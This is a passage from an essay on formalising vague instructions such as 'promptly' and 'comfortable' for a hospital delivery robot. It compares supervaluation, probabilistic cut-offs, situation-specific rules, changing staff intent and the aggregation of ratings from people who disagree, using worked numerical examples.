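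For the robot, suppose the acceptable cut-offs for "promptly" range from 5 to 15 minutes and those for "comfortable" from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. A run is "prompt and comfortable" under every sharpening only if it takes at most 5 minutes and stays at least 1.5 metres from everyone. This is an ordinary Boolean check with the strictest cut-offs. Run A and Run B both fail it, but both pass with the most lenient cut-offs, so under supervaluation "prompt and comfortable" is neither true nor false of either run.

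Supervaluation also can't rank the two runs, because some sharpenings accept only Run A and others accept only Run B. A related theory, subvaluation, counts a statement as true if at least one sharpening makes it true. Both runs would then pass, which is too lenient for a safety rule.

Checking takes more work if the strictest reading of one rule is the most lenient reading of another. Counting more patients as asleep, for example, makes the rule about quiet messages stricter and the rule about audible ones more lenient. The engineer may then have to check every combination of cut-offs, and four words with ten cut-offs each give 10,000 combinations. For the dozing patient, no volume satisfies both rules under every sharpening, so supervaluation no longer favours the mumble but leaves the robot without an acceptable option.

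Higher-order vagueness also arises here, because someone has to decide whether 15 minutes is still an acceptable cut-off for "promptly" and 16 is not. Supervaluationists can say that some cut-offs are neither acceptable nor unacceptable, but the boundary of this middle group is then vague too, and so on.

### Probability over interpretations

An engineer can ask how probable it is that a run meets the cut-off the nurse had in mind, instead of requiring the run to pass under every cut-off. If every cut-off for "promptly" between 5 and 15 minutes is equally likely, a seven-minute delivery is prompt with probability 0.8. The sloping line gives the same number, and the other three degrees of Runs A and B also equal the corresponding probabilities. But the probabilities combine differently, because the result depends on how the two cut-offs vary together.

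| How the nurse's cut-offs are related | Run A | Run B | More likely to be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.32 | 0.30 | A |
| Strict about time means equally strict about distance | 0.4 | 0.5 | B |
| Strict about time means equally lenient about distance | 0.2 | 0.1 | A |

These are the results of the product, the minimum and the Łukasiewicz "and". Each connective corresponds here to a different assumption about the nurse. As Elkan notes, the probability of an "and" must lie between the Łukasiewicz value and the minimum, so the separate probabilities alone don't show which run is more likely to be acceptable.

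"Prompt and not prompt" has probability 0 under any of these assumptions, and "prompt and prompt" has the same probability as "prompt". Edgington's degrees of truth also follow the rules of probability, so she avoids Fine's objection without giving up degrees. The drawback is that somebody has to estimate how the cut-offs are related, and the number of relationships grows quickly as a specification gets longer.

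It is less clear what the probability is about. On one theory of vagueness, "promptly" has a sharp cut-off that nobody can know. Alxatib and Pelletier report that Bonini and colleagues defended this view in 1999 with surveys of Italian speakers. On average, people gave 178.9 centimetres as the smallest height at which "tall" is true and 165.7 as the greatest at which it is false. Bonini and colleagues took the gap as a sign that speakers do not know where the boundary lies. In *Vagueness, logic and use*, Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach (2011) found methodological problems in the surveys, and their revised experiments did not give the same results.

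A cut-off can be a useful variable in a model that predicts which deliveries the nurse will accept, even if she never had one in mind and the engineer therefore has no actual cut-off to be uncertain about. The philosopher Paul Égré uses roughly this kind of model for judgements about words like "tall", in which people compare a noisy impression of someone's height with a subjective criterion. From this he derives patterns in how people accept borderline contradictions. Blutner, Pothos and Bruza, in *A quantum probability perspective on borderline vagueness*, tried a more standard probabilistic model on such data and found that it could not adequately explain them.

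A good prediction of the nurse's answers may be enough for the robot, and it also makes deciding when to ask her easier. If a run is acceptable with probability 0.5, one question could resolve the doubt, but if it is acceptable to degree 0.5, asking her won't change that.

### Meaning that depends on the situation

Many statements that seem partly true are true for one purpose and false for another. A nurse who asks whether there is water by the bed usually wants to know if the patient can have a drink, so the water in a vase of flowers doesn't count. If she is about to plug in an electrical monitor, that water counts. Giving the statement "there is water by the bed" a truth degree of 0.5 would be wrong in both cases.

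On this view, the specification should name each situation and give it a separate rule. Suppose urgent medicine must arrive within 8 minutes, with a distance of at least 0.8 metres, and routine medicine within 12 minutes, with a distance of at least 1 metre. Under these ordinary Boolean checks, Run A passes if its medicine was urgent and fails if it was routine, and the reverse is true of Run B.

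The connectives may depend on the situation too. Chandrasekaran's group studied how doctors weigh evidence for a disease and found that no fixed formula described it. How doctors combined two test results depended on the tests, the suspected disease and the decision they had to make. The group therefore recorded the experts' rule for each combination instead of deriving it from a general "and".

This takes a lot of work, because someone has to list the situations and the robot has to recognise which one it is in. "Urgent" is also vague, so a painkiller on the border between urgent and routine would bring back a sudden jump in the limit from 8 minutes to 12. A designer could use separate curves for the clear situations and blend them for borderline ones. That would again require degrees, but fewer of them would have to represent differences in purpose.

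### A requirement nobody wrote down

Suppose Runs A and B took place at night, and on Run A the robot shone its headlamp into several rooms. The formula mentions only time and distance, so Run A's score stays the same. Finer degrees of truth would not change that, and neither would supervaluation, because every acceptable reading of "promptly" concerns time.

Probability doesn't help much more. An engineer can list possible readings of the instruction and give each a probability, but Bayesian calculation doesn't produce a reading that nobody thought of. Reserving 10 per cent for "something is missing" would be more honest, but it would lower the engineer's confidence in both runs without showing that the headlamp made one of them worse.

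### Intent that changes

Staff sometimes have no intention yet about a case that the robot meets. In a 1902 definition quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Sanders Peirce called a statement vague if it is uncertain whether the speaker would have counted some possible situation as included, and this is because "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate".

A patient who is hard of hearing may want the robot to come much closer than half a metre. The staff who asked for a comfortable distance had not thought of her, so they have to make a new decision when an engineer asks about her case. It is reasonable to fit a curve to their answer, but the curve doesn't describe what they originally meant.

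People also change their minds. Suppose a nurse prefers Run A in January and Run B in June, and the formula is a weighted mean of comfort and promptness. Her first answer requires a weight below 0.6 on comfort, and her second requires a weight above 0.6. Software that treats the two answers as equally good evidence might set the weight to exactly 0.6, which makes the runs tie, although she preferred one of them each time.

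The June answer deserves more weight if she has since watched patients flinch as the robot passed, and may deserve less if she was just annoyed with the robot that day. The recorded answers are the same in both cases, so the engineer has to record her reasons along with her choices. If the June answer stands, the engineer has to redo any proof based on the January formula, even though the robot hasn't changed.

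### People who disagree

Averaging people's degrees can hide that everybody objects to a run. Suppose a nurse and a patient each rate the same run.

| | Prompt | Comfortable | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Patient | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each of them gives the run 0.1 overall, but the formula yields 0.5 if the engineer averages the ratings before taking the minimum. The minimum of the averages is never lower than the average of the minimums, so averaging first either leaves the score unchanged or makes it too high. With the ordinary mean as "and", the order makes no difference, but both people's overall scores are 0.5, so the result doesn't show that they disagreed.

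Averaging people's ratings also assumes that one person's 0.5 means the same as another's, so the scale problem arises between people as well as between words. And it lets a large group outvote a small one. If nine staff members rate a distance as comfortable to degree 1 and the only patient rates it 0, the average is 0.9.

Jilk's work on verification sets this problem aside by assuming that people agree about which consequences are desirable, though he calls reaching such agreement extremely difficult. A hospital can't assume that agreement, but it can compute the formula separately for each person and report the lowest score next to the average, which would expose the problem in both examples. Somebody then has to decide whose low score is enough to reject a run, and for the distance at which a robot passes a bed, the person lying in the bed has the best claim.
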